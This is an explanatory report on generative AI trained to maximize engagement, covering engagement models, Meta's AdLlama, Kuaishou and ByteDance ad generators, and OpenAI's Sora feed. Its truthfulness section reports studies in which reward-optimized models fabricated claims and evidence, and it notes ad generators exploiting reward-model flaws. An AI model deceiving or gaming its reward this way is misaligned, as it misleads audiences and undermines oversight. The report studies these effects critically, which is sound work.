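# Generative systems trained to maximize engagement: risks, and lessons from slot machines and ultra-processed food

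## What it means to train a content generator on engagement

Engagement is what people measurably do with a digital product, such as clicking, watching, replying, staying for a while or coming back the next day. Most large platforms use predictions of this behaviour to decide what each user sees. Generative systems produce new text, images, audio or video, and a developer can use the same engagement data to adjust one until its outputs draw more clicks or hold viewers longer. Engagement then shapes the content itself as well as its ranking.

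Whether people are better off with content made this way is a new and open question. A similar question applies to two older products, slot machines and ultra-processed food (industrial formulations made largely from refined ingredients and additives). Their makers also watched how much customers consumed, and both products have a long record of research and regulation.

### Ranking and generating

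Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with people from seven major platforms. They define engagement narrowly, as an action on an item, such as a like, a comment or time spent watching, and call a user's choice to return "retention". Broader definitions of engagement also include return visits and session length. The choice of measure matters. Click-through rate, which is clicks divided by the number of times an item was shown, measures a headline's appeal before anyone has read the article, while watch time measures what happens after the click. When YouTube moved in 2012 from maximizing clicks to maximizing a mix of clicks and watch time, it reported fewer clicks at first and higher retention later.

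A ranking system orders existing items. For each item, it estimates the probability that the user will like, comment, share or linger, multiplies each estimate by a weight, and adds up the results. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes this sum as the core of a social media feed, but notes that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement", since real systems add many other terms for quality or variety. Ranking still has a large effect on behaviour. In experiments in 2020, people switched to roughly chronological feeds spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, averaged over three months.

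However, a ranking system can't show the clip that would keep a certain viewer watching for another hour if nobody has made it. *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (2025) uses the term "catalog-bound" for this limit. A generative system has no catalogue and can in principle produce any sequence of words or frames, so training it to maximize a score amounts to searching possible content for whatever scores well. *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (2025) proposes creating new images for each user. Its reasoning is roughly that people seldom spell out what they like, and that their clicks and likes carry more detailed information about it.

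### Reward, reward models and reinforcement learning

The reward is the number that training is designed to increase. It might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, or seconds watched, or a weighted sum of several actions. Anything not included in the reward has no influence on training, including whether the viewer later regretted staying up to watch.

Showing every draft to real users would be slow, so developers often train a reward model to predict an output's reward before any user sees it. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested such predictions on randomized headline tests from the news site Upworthy, where different readers saw different headlines on the same article. When asked which of two headlines it would click, a language model with 8 billion parameters picked the winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. It favoured headlines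 phrased as questions, which in fact lowered clicks. After training on click records, the same model picked the winner in 86.5% of 2,892 new pairs. Claude Opus 5.5, a leading commercial model, picked the winner 72.1% of the time when asked. Prediction was much weaker for some other behaviour, such as watch time, where every model that saw only text performed close to chance.

In each cycle of reinforcement learning, the generator produces outputs, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the generator's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Nobody has to specify what a good output looks like, and the generator may exploit mistakes in the reward model. Chatbot developers already use this method with human ratings. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) explains that the reward model in this case is meant to capture which responses a user would "like". If developers replace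 the ratings with records of behaviour, the same method optimizes engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a simulated user, which predicts whether a person will like, share, save, dislike or comment on a video. The simulator's instructions include a warning that people who like a video don't always press the like button.

### Three routes from engagement to content

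Direct training changes the generator's weights so that its outputs score higher on engagement. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has done this with advertising. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) reports a small research example. A model fine-tuned on the most-liked comments wrote new comments with a predicted engagement score of 7.25, against 2.20 for a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen comments. Another model produced those scores, so the result shows that training can raise a generator's predicted engagement, but not that real viewers would have responded.

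Selection by ranking leaves the generator unchanged. The generator produces clips of every kind, and the ranking system gives more exposure to those that users engage with. The audience therefore sees a mix of clips much like the one it would see if the generator had been trained on engagement.

In producer iteration, people do the learning by making content with generative tools, watching the metrics and producing more of whatever performed well. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes "AI slop" as low-quality material that people mass-produce with little effort, usually for clicks, views and advertising revenue. With free trials and low prices, another attempt costs almost nothing. The practice predates generative tools. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that a substantial share of the most popular Facebook pages aimed at American identity groups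 had administrators abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, whose main tactic was reposting copied material that had already drawn high engagement.

Selection and iteration usually reinforce each other. Open Forum's *The rotten fruit of AI slop* describes how engagement brings visibility, which encourages people to make more of the same. A compulsively watchable AI video is therefore very weak evidence of how the model behind it was trained. Showing that a model was trained directly on engagement requires knowing what the reward was.

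### Why the longest session need not be the best one

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which higher engagement does not always mean greater benefit to users, even when a company only wants to please them. It introduces the model with the example of a party host who puts out potato chips, sees the bowl empty and refills it. Some guests are pleased, but others were hoping the host would take the bowl away, even as they reached for it.

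Each user in the model has two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If the item just consumed appealed to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise, the reflective self compares staying with other uses of the time. In the model, this judgement represents the user's real interest. Content that appeals strongly to the impulsive self is "moreish", like food that makes one want another bite.

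Suppose a viewer continues after each clip with probability p. The viewer always sees the first clip, sees the second with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − p) clips. In one stream, p = 0.5, and each clip is worth 3 to the viewer and takes time worth 1. The average session has 2 clips and a net value of 2 × (3 − 1) = +4. In another stream, p = 0.9, and each clip is worth only 0.5 but still takes time worth 1. The average session has 10 clips and a net value of 10 × (0.5 − 1) = −5. An engagement objective favors the second stream, even though it leaves the viewer worse off than not watching at all.

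The full model separates two reasons for continuing. After each item the reflective self remains interested with probability q. Once that interest has run out, p determines how long the impulsive self carries on regardless. With v for the average value of an item and W for the value of the same time spent elsewhere:

- expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected worth to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

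In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the user wanted and the second covers the overrun. Setting v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and changing only the moreishness, gives these results:

| Moreishness (p) | Items wanted | Overrun | Session length | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | +4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | +3 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 11, if the user comes | −5 |

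The condition in the last row matters because the reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and in this model it foresees the overrun. At p = 0.9 the user stays away and engagement drops to zero. If a company kept raising moreishness, sessions would lengthen steadily until the user stopped opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement along this path peaks where the user's benefit is exactly zero. So the −5 stream in the simpler example can win only if users misjudge what will happen once they start, or start without choosing to, for instance through a video embedded on another site.

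Engagement can still be a good sign, because better content also lengthens sessions, but a company cannot tell from session length alone which kind of improvement it has made. If no item is very moreish and all are of roughly equal value, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the salad case, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing benefit. Where the two goals conflict, the most engaging content is either more moreish or holds the user's interest longer while giving less value per item, like a series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

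The paper is about choosing content, but one of its results suggests what changes when a company can make it. Mixing existing sources in a feed yields a weighted average of their moreishness, interest and value. A generator can go outside that range, so it could make something more moreish than any existing source, or something better. Adding options can raise the maximum engagement available but cannot lower it, while the user's benefit at that maximum may rise or fall. Kleinberg and colleagues thought it was beginning to stretch the metaphor to imagine a host who could "bioengineer chips with incredible precision", but it is not much of a stretch for a generator trained directly on engagement.

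The model is theoretical and simplified. Its users do not form habits, and its items are independent of one another. It also assumes that the reflective self is right, which someone who sees nothing wrong with an evening of silly videos may well dispute. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) assumes less about the user's inner life. It gives each item an "enrichment" value, which stands for whatever the user really wants, and a separate "temptation" value. In this model, people weigh both when they choose an item but give enrichment more weight when they rate it afterwards, so ratings carry information that choices do not. Offering only enriching items also fails, because people may not watch them. One of the three researchers, for example, ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later.

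### Whether dissatisfied users leave

A common reply is that the problem corrects itself, because people who regret using a product eventually stop, so a company that wants revenue next year has to serve their interests. Decent evidence supports this. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook removed some quality adjustments, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

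Both companies found out because they kept measuring. Experiments that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and results from that period would have led both companies to the wrong conclusion. A company can also be misled if it measures only the users who remain. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking the number of users alongside session length, since longer sessions among fewer people are a warning sign.

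Even when a company measures departures well, they correct only part of the problem. In the model, the threat of leaving stops the company from pushing users' net benefit below zero, but doesn't keep it above zero. The threat is weaker still if the alternatives are equally tempting and empty, or if the user keeps trying to stop and failing. Users can also stay because other people do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments about TikTok and Instagram with college students, using real incentives. By the standard measure, the platforms benefited their users. The benefit turned negative once the calculation included the harm a platform does to people who stay off it. Some active users would have preferred the platform not to exist, but quitting alone would have left them worse off than staying.

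### Compulsive use, wanting and liking

Compulsive use is use that continues against the user's considered wish, whether or not the user has a clinical diagnosis. It is closely related to a self-control problem, which is the gap between how much people use a product and how much they would choose in advance to use it. The overrun in the model above is one way to picture that gap.

Heavy use is not necessarily compulsive. Someone who spends three hours a day on video calls with distant family, and is glad of it, is a heavy user but not a compulsive one. *When time slows down*, a paper on social media addiction, finds that total time is an unreliable indicator when taken alone. Habit also differs from compulsion. In the classic sense, a habit is an automatic response to a cue, and it surfaces when attention is elsewhere. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson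 and Berridge, 2024) retells the story of a man who was explaining that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke, until his caller pointed out that he was smoking. A habit of that kind can lapse once the person notices it, but a compulsion continues.

Clinical addiction requires a cluster of symptoms, such as craving, withdrawal, loss of control and continued use despite harm. Nature Asia's *Psychology* (2025) reports that when the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms indicating a risk of addiction. People evidently use the word loosely. However, the 2% figure is not an estimate of compulsive use, because a person can regularly scroll for longer than they meant to without craving or withdrawal.

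Since the late 1980s, Robinson and Berridge have distinguished "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it, which helps explain how such use is possible. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate of their own accord, yet still showed the facial signs of enjoyment when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. In some people with addictions, wanting grows while liking stays level. A ten-year study of drinkers found this pattern in those who developed alcohol use disorder. Robinson and Berridge built the theory for drugs, and they now think it also fits some people with behavioural addictions such as compulsive gambling. They offer little direct evidence that it applies to ordinary scrolling.

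Most engagement measures record something closer to wanting than to liking. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". People may also like something without approving of it on reflection, as when a guest enjoys every chip in a bowl but wishes they had been served fewer.

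### Where the comparisons with food and gambling come from

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, brought the gambling comparison to a wide audience with a 2016 essay that likened checking a phone to pulling the lever of a slot machine. The comparison is based on timing and uncertainty, since the next pull or swipe might bring something good. Laboratory work gives it some support. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that were drawn more strongly to a cue followed by food half the time than to one followed by food every time.

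The food comparison is about what goes into the product. In June 2024 the writer Cal Newport called social media "ultra-processed content". He likened books to whole foods, radio and television to white bread or canned soup, and social media to a bag of Doritos. Recommendation algorithms, he argued, take users' posts, a cheap raw material, and recombine them into something hard to resist, while the people posting adapt to whatever the algorithm promotes. One reader pointed to an earlier comparison of information with diet, Clay Johnson's book *The Information Diet*. Another raised the better objection that processing is not what does the harm, since editing is also a kind of processing and often improves a text.

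Writers have since applied the comparison to AI. The Consumer Federation of America's *Food Industry Excess Offers a Warning on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the engineering of processed food as a cautionary tale. Companion chatbots offer a continuing personal relationship or role-play, and in *AI is an Ultra-Processed Communication Product*, the sociologist Kent McClelland (2026) writes that companies may have "sweetened" them with fawning agreement to make them habit-forming. McClelland adds that convenience foods often fill a need and that chatbots can be useful.

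Kleinberg and colleagues use the food analogy throughout their paper, but they also identify two ways it fails. New kinds of content appear daily, while new foods reach the market slowly. A restaurant also knows the nutritional content of what it serves, whereas a platform has no comparable information about a video and usually has to infer its value from the behaviour the platform is trying to increase.

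## Advertising generators trained on clicks

The clearest published cases of direct training come from advertising. Platforms count every click on an ad, and advertisers often run several versions of the same ad at once, so platforms have large records of which wording or footage drew a response. Meta has used such records to train a model that writes ad text, and Kuaishou has used its own to train a system that makes whole video ads.

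### Meta's AdLlama

Meta offers advertisers a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser types some ad text, a language model suggests variations, and the advertiser can use, edit or ignore them. One ad can carry up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system favours those that perform best. When the tool launched in November 2023, it ran on a model trained to imitate examples of rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained to raise click-through rate.

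The training data came from tests that advertisers had long been running on Meta before the tool existed. They wrote several texts for one ad, and Meta tested them while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. Any difference in click-through rate between two versions therefore comes from the text or from chance. The team kept English texts with at least 2,000 views each, formed about 7 million pairs, and marked which text in each pair had drawn more clicks.

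From these pairs they trained a reward model that gives every text a score, r. The scores translate into a probability that one text beats another:

- P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. The team also tried predicting click-through rates directly, but that version was worse at ordering similar texts, which the generator needs. Even the better version picked the winner in only about 57% of new pairs, far below the accuracy of Jung and An's trained model on Upworthy headlines.

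A judge this weak can still point a generator in the right direction on average, but it leaves plenty of mistakes to exploit. Meta therefore subtracted two penalties from the score during reinforcement learning:

- reward = r − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from. The length penalty counters the model's tendency to write ever longer ads. β and α set the size of the two penalties. Even with both penalties, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant after a certain amount of training, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The team therefore chose a version of the model saved before the decline, using another reward model trained on different data and a small round of human judgements to help pick it.

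The A/B test ran for ten weeks, from February to April 2024. Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or an improved imitation model, and they created about 640,000 ad variations in total. Click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two extra clicks per thousand views. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

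Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average, against 16.8), though not more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. But extra variations also give Meta's delivery system more to choose from, so some of the 6.7% increase in click-through rate may come from how the system ranks and selects variations instead of from better writing. The test cannot separate the two effects.

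### From a viewer's interests to a finished video

AdLlama rewrites only a few sentences of an advertiser's ad, while Kuaishou's system generates the entire video and aims it at particular interests. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's use for advertising on a platform with over 400 million daily users.

The system first turns existing videos into codes. A model that handles both images and text produces two long lists of numbers for each video. One describes the content, such as objects and topics, and the other describes the creative style, such as rhythm and atmosphere. The system then compresses each list into four codes. The first code identifies the closest of 8,192 reference patterns, and each later code makes the description more exact by identifying the pattern closest to what the earlier codes missed.

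A recommendation model then uses a user's age, gender, region, device and past behaviour to predict the codes of a video that would interest them. It predicts the codes one at a time, much as a language model predicts the next word, and takes about a tenth of a second. Kuaishou was already running such a model, but used the predicted codes only to look up existing ads.

The new system also sends the codes to a language model, which writes instructions for each shot's content, camera movement, pace of cuts and style. This model learned by imitating scripts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for existing videos. For an ad, it also receives information about the product.

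Finally, three software agents make the video, using the same language model in different roles. The visual agent plans the storyboard, the audio agent adds speech and music, and the effects agent adds subtitles, transitions and prompts to buy. They use separate video generators and editing tools, and may revise the result at most twice. In the paper's example, the viewer is a woman aged 25 to 34 whose history suggests an interest in baby care, household essentials and good value. The system converts her profile into codes, uses them to produce a shot list, and then makes the ad from that list.

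The agents need about 180 seconds per video, which is far too slow for someone scrolling through a feed. Kuaishou therefore makes the videos ahead of time and stores them under codes for content and style. If a viewer's predicted codes match a stored video on both, that video plays at once. If only the content matches, the viewer gets a stored video with that content, and the system queues the missing style for production. If the content doesn't match either, the viewer gets the nearest available video. The system thus personalizes ads to a set of codes, which many viewers may share.

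In live A/B tests, the full system earned 1.87% more ad revenue than the strongest baseline, Kuaishou's existing model for predicting codes and looking up ads. Using improved codes to look up existing ads, without generating anything, raised revenue by 0.90%, about half of the full gain. The paper gives no confidence interval or test duration.

Cheng and colleagues also did not establish how much the training on user feedback contributed. They tested removing other parts of the reward but kept user feedback in every version. Meta's experiment is more informative on this point, because AdLlama and the model it was compared with shared a base model and differed mainly in whether they were trained on clicks.

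### What the reward counts

Kuaishou's reward treats user feedback as the goal and everything else as a constraint:

- R = R_feedback − Σ λ_c × max(0, τ_c − R_c)

R_feedback combines observed actions, such as clicks, likes and purchases, with predictions from the platform's ranking models, which fill the gaps where real responses are scarce or slow to arrive. Each constraint c, either video quality or fit to the predicted interests, has a threshold τ. A video that falls short of a threshold is penalized by λ times the shortfall. During training, λ adjusts according to how badly the outputs miss the threshold. For the video agents, Kuaishou set both thresholds 1.1 standard deviations above the average before reinforcement learning, so a typical earlier video would have fallen short of both.

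Suppose λ = 2 and two clips, A and B, both fit the viewer's interests well enough. A draws more feedback but looks a little shoddy. The lower half of the table adds a constraint based on a score for the viewer's welfare, which Kuaishou's reward does not have. The welfare score might come from asking people the next day whether a clip had been worth their time.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
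| User feedback | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Quality (threshold 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Reward** | 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = **0.7** | **0.65** |
| Welfare (threshold 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Reward with welfare constraint** | 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = **0.1** | **0.65** |

Without the welfare constraint, A wins, and training makes clips like A more common. With it, B wins easily.

A stricter quality constraint would not replace the welfare constraint. If λ were above 2.5, B would win without any welfare score, but only until the generator learned to make A look better. Once A's quality reached 0.6, A would score 0.9 whatever the value of λ. A welfare constraint, however, only sets a minimum. B scores no higher with a welfare score of 0.6 than with 0.5, so the generator isn't rewarded for making clips that are better for people than the threshold requires.

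Neither Meta nor Kuaishou measured welfare in these papers. Kuaishou had three AI models and 20 people, including engineers, product managers and advertising clients, judge its videos. The instructions for scoring quality give up to 25 points out of 100 for features such as an opening hook built on suspense or a "pain-point", and an urgent call to action, so a high score can partly reflect how well a video grabs attention. *Interactor* (2026), about a system for writing search ads, reports a gain in "user experience" alongside a 0.74% rise in revenue. But it measures user experience by the share of ads that human evaluators gave the top grade for content quality, which is weak evidence of whether the ads benefited users.

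### Adding a standard other than clicks

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained a video ad system on clicks and a separate standard based on human judgement. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that first chooses from more than a dozen strategies, such as replacing the music, remixing old clips or generating new footage. It then drafts a detailed plan for video generators and editing tools to carry out.

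A platform's ranking system normally shows some ads far more than others, which distorts comparisons of their clicks. To avoid this, ByteDance set aside some traffic, attached 12 generated videos to each product and showed them at random. A reward model trained on the most and least clicked video for each product picked the more clicked video in 60.85% of new pairs.

A separate reward model was trained on human annotators' comparisons of videos, which they judged by TikTok's quality standards. It was meant to catch defects and clickbait that clicks alone might reward. The model matched the annotators' choices on 69.5% of new pairs but matched the click results on only 53.3%, where chance would give 50%. Some of the mismatch with clicks is noise, because the model predicts the annotators' choices imperfectly. Still, a platform evidently can't rely on clicks to make ads meet these standards.

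Bu and colleagues then trained the drafting stage on each reward alone and on a mixture of the two. They compared the resulting videos with those made before any reinforcement learning:

| Trained on | Wins on predicted clicks | Wins on human standards |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Human standards only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Including the human standards in training barely reduced predicted clicks. Training on clicks alone did not make the videos worse by those standards, and improved them very slightly. The same reward models were used for training and evaluation, so people might see smaller differences. The standards measure advertising quality, including how strongly a video grabs attention. In live tests on TikTok, reinforcement learning raised click-through rate by 2.72% and conversion rate (roughly the share of clicks that lead to a purchase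 or similar action) by 2.63%.

A generator need not be trained on clicks to raise them by this much. Kuaishou reported a similar rise for a newer system whose training reward doesn't include clicks. *MAPS* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a script-writing model that learns from automatic checks and AI judges. The judges score how well a script suits the viewer's profile and whether it describes the product accurately and without exaggeration. After an ad has run, another agent examines how users responded and revises the profile or the script, without changing the model's weights. Click-through rate was 2.87% higher than with a system that chose from existing ads. ByteDance instead compared two versions of the same generator, so the two results don't show which kind of reward works better.

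Advertisers can also optimize ads without training the generator. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), a model trained on past experiments ranks candidates from a frozen generator, and a live test determines the winners. Outside advertising, published examples of direct training on real engagement include small projects such as Walter, a prototype that writes posts for the social network Bluesky. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) reward Walter for resembling past posts that got unusually high engagement for their authors, but they leave a full evaluation to future work.

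### What happens to truthfulness

An ad can gain clicks by describing a product well or by misrepresenting it. The AdLlama and Kuaishou papers don't report whether training made ads less accurate. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied this question with simulated audiences. Two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

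For each item, the model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Another language model played all 20, each with a different personality profile. The first model then trained on the version that the majority preferred. In a variant of the method, it also learned to predict the simulated people's comments. The instructions required the model to stay truthful throughout. Afterwards, an AI checker looked for false claims and other problems in the model's texts for 1,024 new items per task.

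These are some of the results for the variant that used comments:

| Task and model | Wins against untrained model | Texts with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The most striking change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024. One of them put the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan at 80, when the source article said at least 78. El and Zou report the rise as a 188.6% increase, which is correct but doesn't show how rare the problem was to begin with.

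The result for sales is much weaker. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is the change from 2.28% to 2.60% in the table. El and Zou ran the checker three times, and in two runs the rate was the same before and after training.

Llama's social media posts became more accurate, so training for an audience doesn't always lead to more falsehood. The outcome also depended on who the simulated people were. El and Zou also tested replacing the personality profiles with demographic details such as age and income. On average, populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims still rose, but election disinformation did not change, and the increase in social media disinformation shrank from 71% to 9%.

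When real people chose between product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly as simulated audiences did. This supports the claim that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that real audiences would reward false ones. A simulated customer sees only the two pitches, whereas a real one can return the product and, as El and Zou note, draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications.

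*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting where invented claims are easier to identify. One model plays the prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and has a fixed list of evidence. Another model plays a juror. The prosecutor is rewarded for how far it raises the juror's belief in guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. With a sceptical juror, the prosecutor went from about one fabricated claim per case to more than six after 100 training steps.

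The team then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misleading or coercive tactic that an AI judge found, much like the welfare penalty in the example above. The average number of such tactics fell by 55% to 57%, depending on the model, with coercion falling more than distortion. Persuasiveness still improved by about 26% or 27%, much less than without the penalty. Other remedies were less effective. Listing the forbidden tactics in the model's instructions helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on, even though the model's written reasoning showed that it could still identify them. Training the model to recognize fabrications made it almost perfect at spotting them but hardly reduced its use of misleading tactics.

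These experiments simulated persuasion, so their numbers don't apply to Facebook or Kuaishou. Still, they show that it isn't safe to assume a generator will stay truthful just because it was instructed to. If the reward doesn't measure accuracy, someone has to check it separately. Meta's tool has one such check, since an advertiser must select each text before it runs, but the advertiser also wants clicks.

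### What more clicks reveal about compulsive use

Two extra clicks per thousand views could come from people who found something they wanted or from people whom the wording misled. Purchase data can help distinguish the two. On TikTok, the conversion rate rose along with clicks, which would be surprising if the extra clicks came mostly from clickbait. But people also make purchases they regret, and Meta's paper does not report purchase data. Meta used clicks as a stand-in because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal.

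Revenue is even harder to interpret, because it depends on advertisers as well as viewers. ByteDance's measure of value to advertisers rose by 9.61%, but the gains in clicks and conversions would explain a rise of only about 5.4%. Bu and colleagues attribute the difference to advertisers who bid more and tend to supply better material. That part of the increase doesn't require a change in viewers' behavior.

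The papers on AdLlama, Kuaishou's system and AgenticGen report no results on session length, return visits or regret, so they don't show whether the trained ads lead to compulsive use. Meta's AdLlama experiment could not have detected a change in users' habits, because it randomized advertisers and the same person could see ads from both groups. A test of compulsive use would need to randomize users instead, show one group the trained ads for months, and track how both groups' behaviour and their own view of it changed.

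Even a small average gain could come from a large effect on a few viewers. Click-through rate would also rise from 3.1% to 3.3% if 99 of every 100 viewers behaved as before and the remaining one went from clicking 3% of ads to clicking 23%. There is no evidence that this happened, but it is consistent with the published figures.

Ads are also a poor place to look for compulsive use. A click on an ad usually takes the viewer away from the feed, so a more effective ad might even shorten the session. In an AI video app or a chatbot conversation, users spend the session on the generated content itself. The training method would need little change to work there, since it only requires a performance measure for each output. Jiang and colleagues propose using it well beyond advertising, for example to adapt online lessons based on students' test scores and engagement.

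## Feeds of AI-generated video

In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed made up entirely of AI-generated clips. Meta put its feed, Vibes, inside the Meta AI app. OpenAI released its feed as a separate app, Sora, named after the company's video model.

### What OpenAI said Sora would optimize

Sora opened on 30 September 2025 to invited iPhone users in the United States and Canada. They typed a description and got a ten-second clip with sound a few minutes later. After making a short recording of themselves, they could appear in their own clips and let friends include them in theirs. They could also scroll through other people's clips and remix them.

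OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) named "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and RL-sloptimized feeds" as concerns. The last term means feeds of junk tuned by reinforcement learning (RL) to hold attention. OpenAI said it was not optimizing for time spent in the feed and had designed the app "to maximize creation, not consumption". By default, the feed favoured people the user followed and clips likely to inspire the user to make something. Users could tell the ranking system what they wanted to see in ordinary words. Teenagers had default limits on scrolling, which their parents could override.

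Maximizing creation still means maximizing a kind of engagement. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists views, likes, comments and remixes among the signals the ranking system might use, along with the user's ChatGPT history unless they turned that off. The system selected clips by ranking them, based on a prediction of which ones a user would like to see and "riff off of". It favored remixes over passive viewing, but OpenAI gave no weights, so outsiders can't tell by how much. Neither post describes training the video generator itself on any of these signals.

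OpenAI also promised to poll users periodically on their wellbeing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a more demanding test in a launch post, writing that most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. If they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would close the service.

That test measures people's considered judgement, which engagement data leaves out. But it can miss a minority who use the app compulsively while the majority is satisfied, and a survey of current users misses everyone who has left. Nobody could have taken the test before OpenAI decided to close the app, because it announced the closure on 24 March 2026, six days before the earliest users reached six months.

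Sora did include the mood checks. Around the time of the announcement, a reporter for The Atlantic was scrolling through the app and saw a pop-up question about how Sora was affecting their mood. The possible answers were thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the reporter chose thumbs-down. Such an answer records how someone feels during a session, but not whether they had meant to be using the app.

### How many people used it

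Sora spent 20 days at the top of the US App Store and reached a million downloads sooner than ChatGPT had, according to *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026). TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman and Bill Peebles on Sora's launch* (2025), a third-party summary of an interview, reports that Sora had 2 million weekly users after ten days and that 70% of users were making videos. These figures describe early adopters soon after launch, when interest was highest.

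Later figures are outside estimates by analytics firms, and they conflict. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, a Wall Street Journal article by Jin and Toonkel (2026), cites Similarweb's estimate that users peaked at roughly a million worldwide soon after launch and later fell below 500,000. Moore cites Sensor Tower's estimate that the app still had more than 3 million daily users on mobile in March 2026.

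An earlier Sensor Tower estimate makes the higher number, 3 million daily users, hard to accept. In December 2025, *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) reported over 12 million downloads and 30-day retention below 8%, compared with more than 30% for top consumer apps. If 8% of 12 million people opened the app on a given day, it would have about 1 million daily users. Reaching 3 million at that rate would take more than 37 million downloads. However, newer users might have stayed longer, and people in their first month would add to the total.

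The blogger Dailey cites another Sensor Tower figure from December, that users spent an average of 13 minutes a day on Sora, compared with 90 on TikTok. Although such a low average could hide a small group of very heavy users, most people who tried Sora evidently had no trouble stopping.

### Why OpenAI closed it

The Sora app and website shut down on 26 April 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the service that let other companies' software use the model. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), the company cited focus and growing demand for computing power. It said the research team would keep working on simulations of the physical world for robotics.

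Jin and Toonkel cite an unnamed source who put Sora's losses at about $1 million a day. They also report that OpenAI needed the chips for a new model and for coding and business products, where it was losing ground to Anthropic. A planned $1 billion investment by Disney, which had agreed to license its characters to Sora, never went through.

A loss of a million dollars a day is about $2 per user per day, or $60 a month, with 500,000 users. With 3 million users, it would still be about $10 per user per month. At launch, OpenAI's only stated plan to make money was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded its computing capacity.

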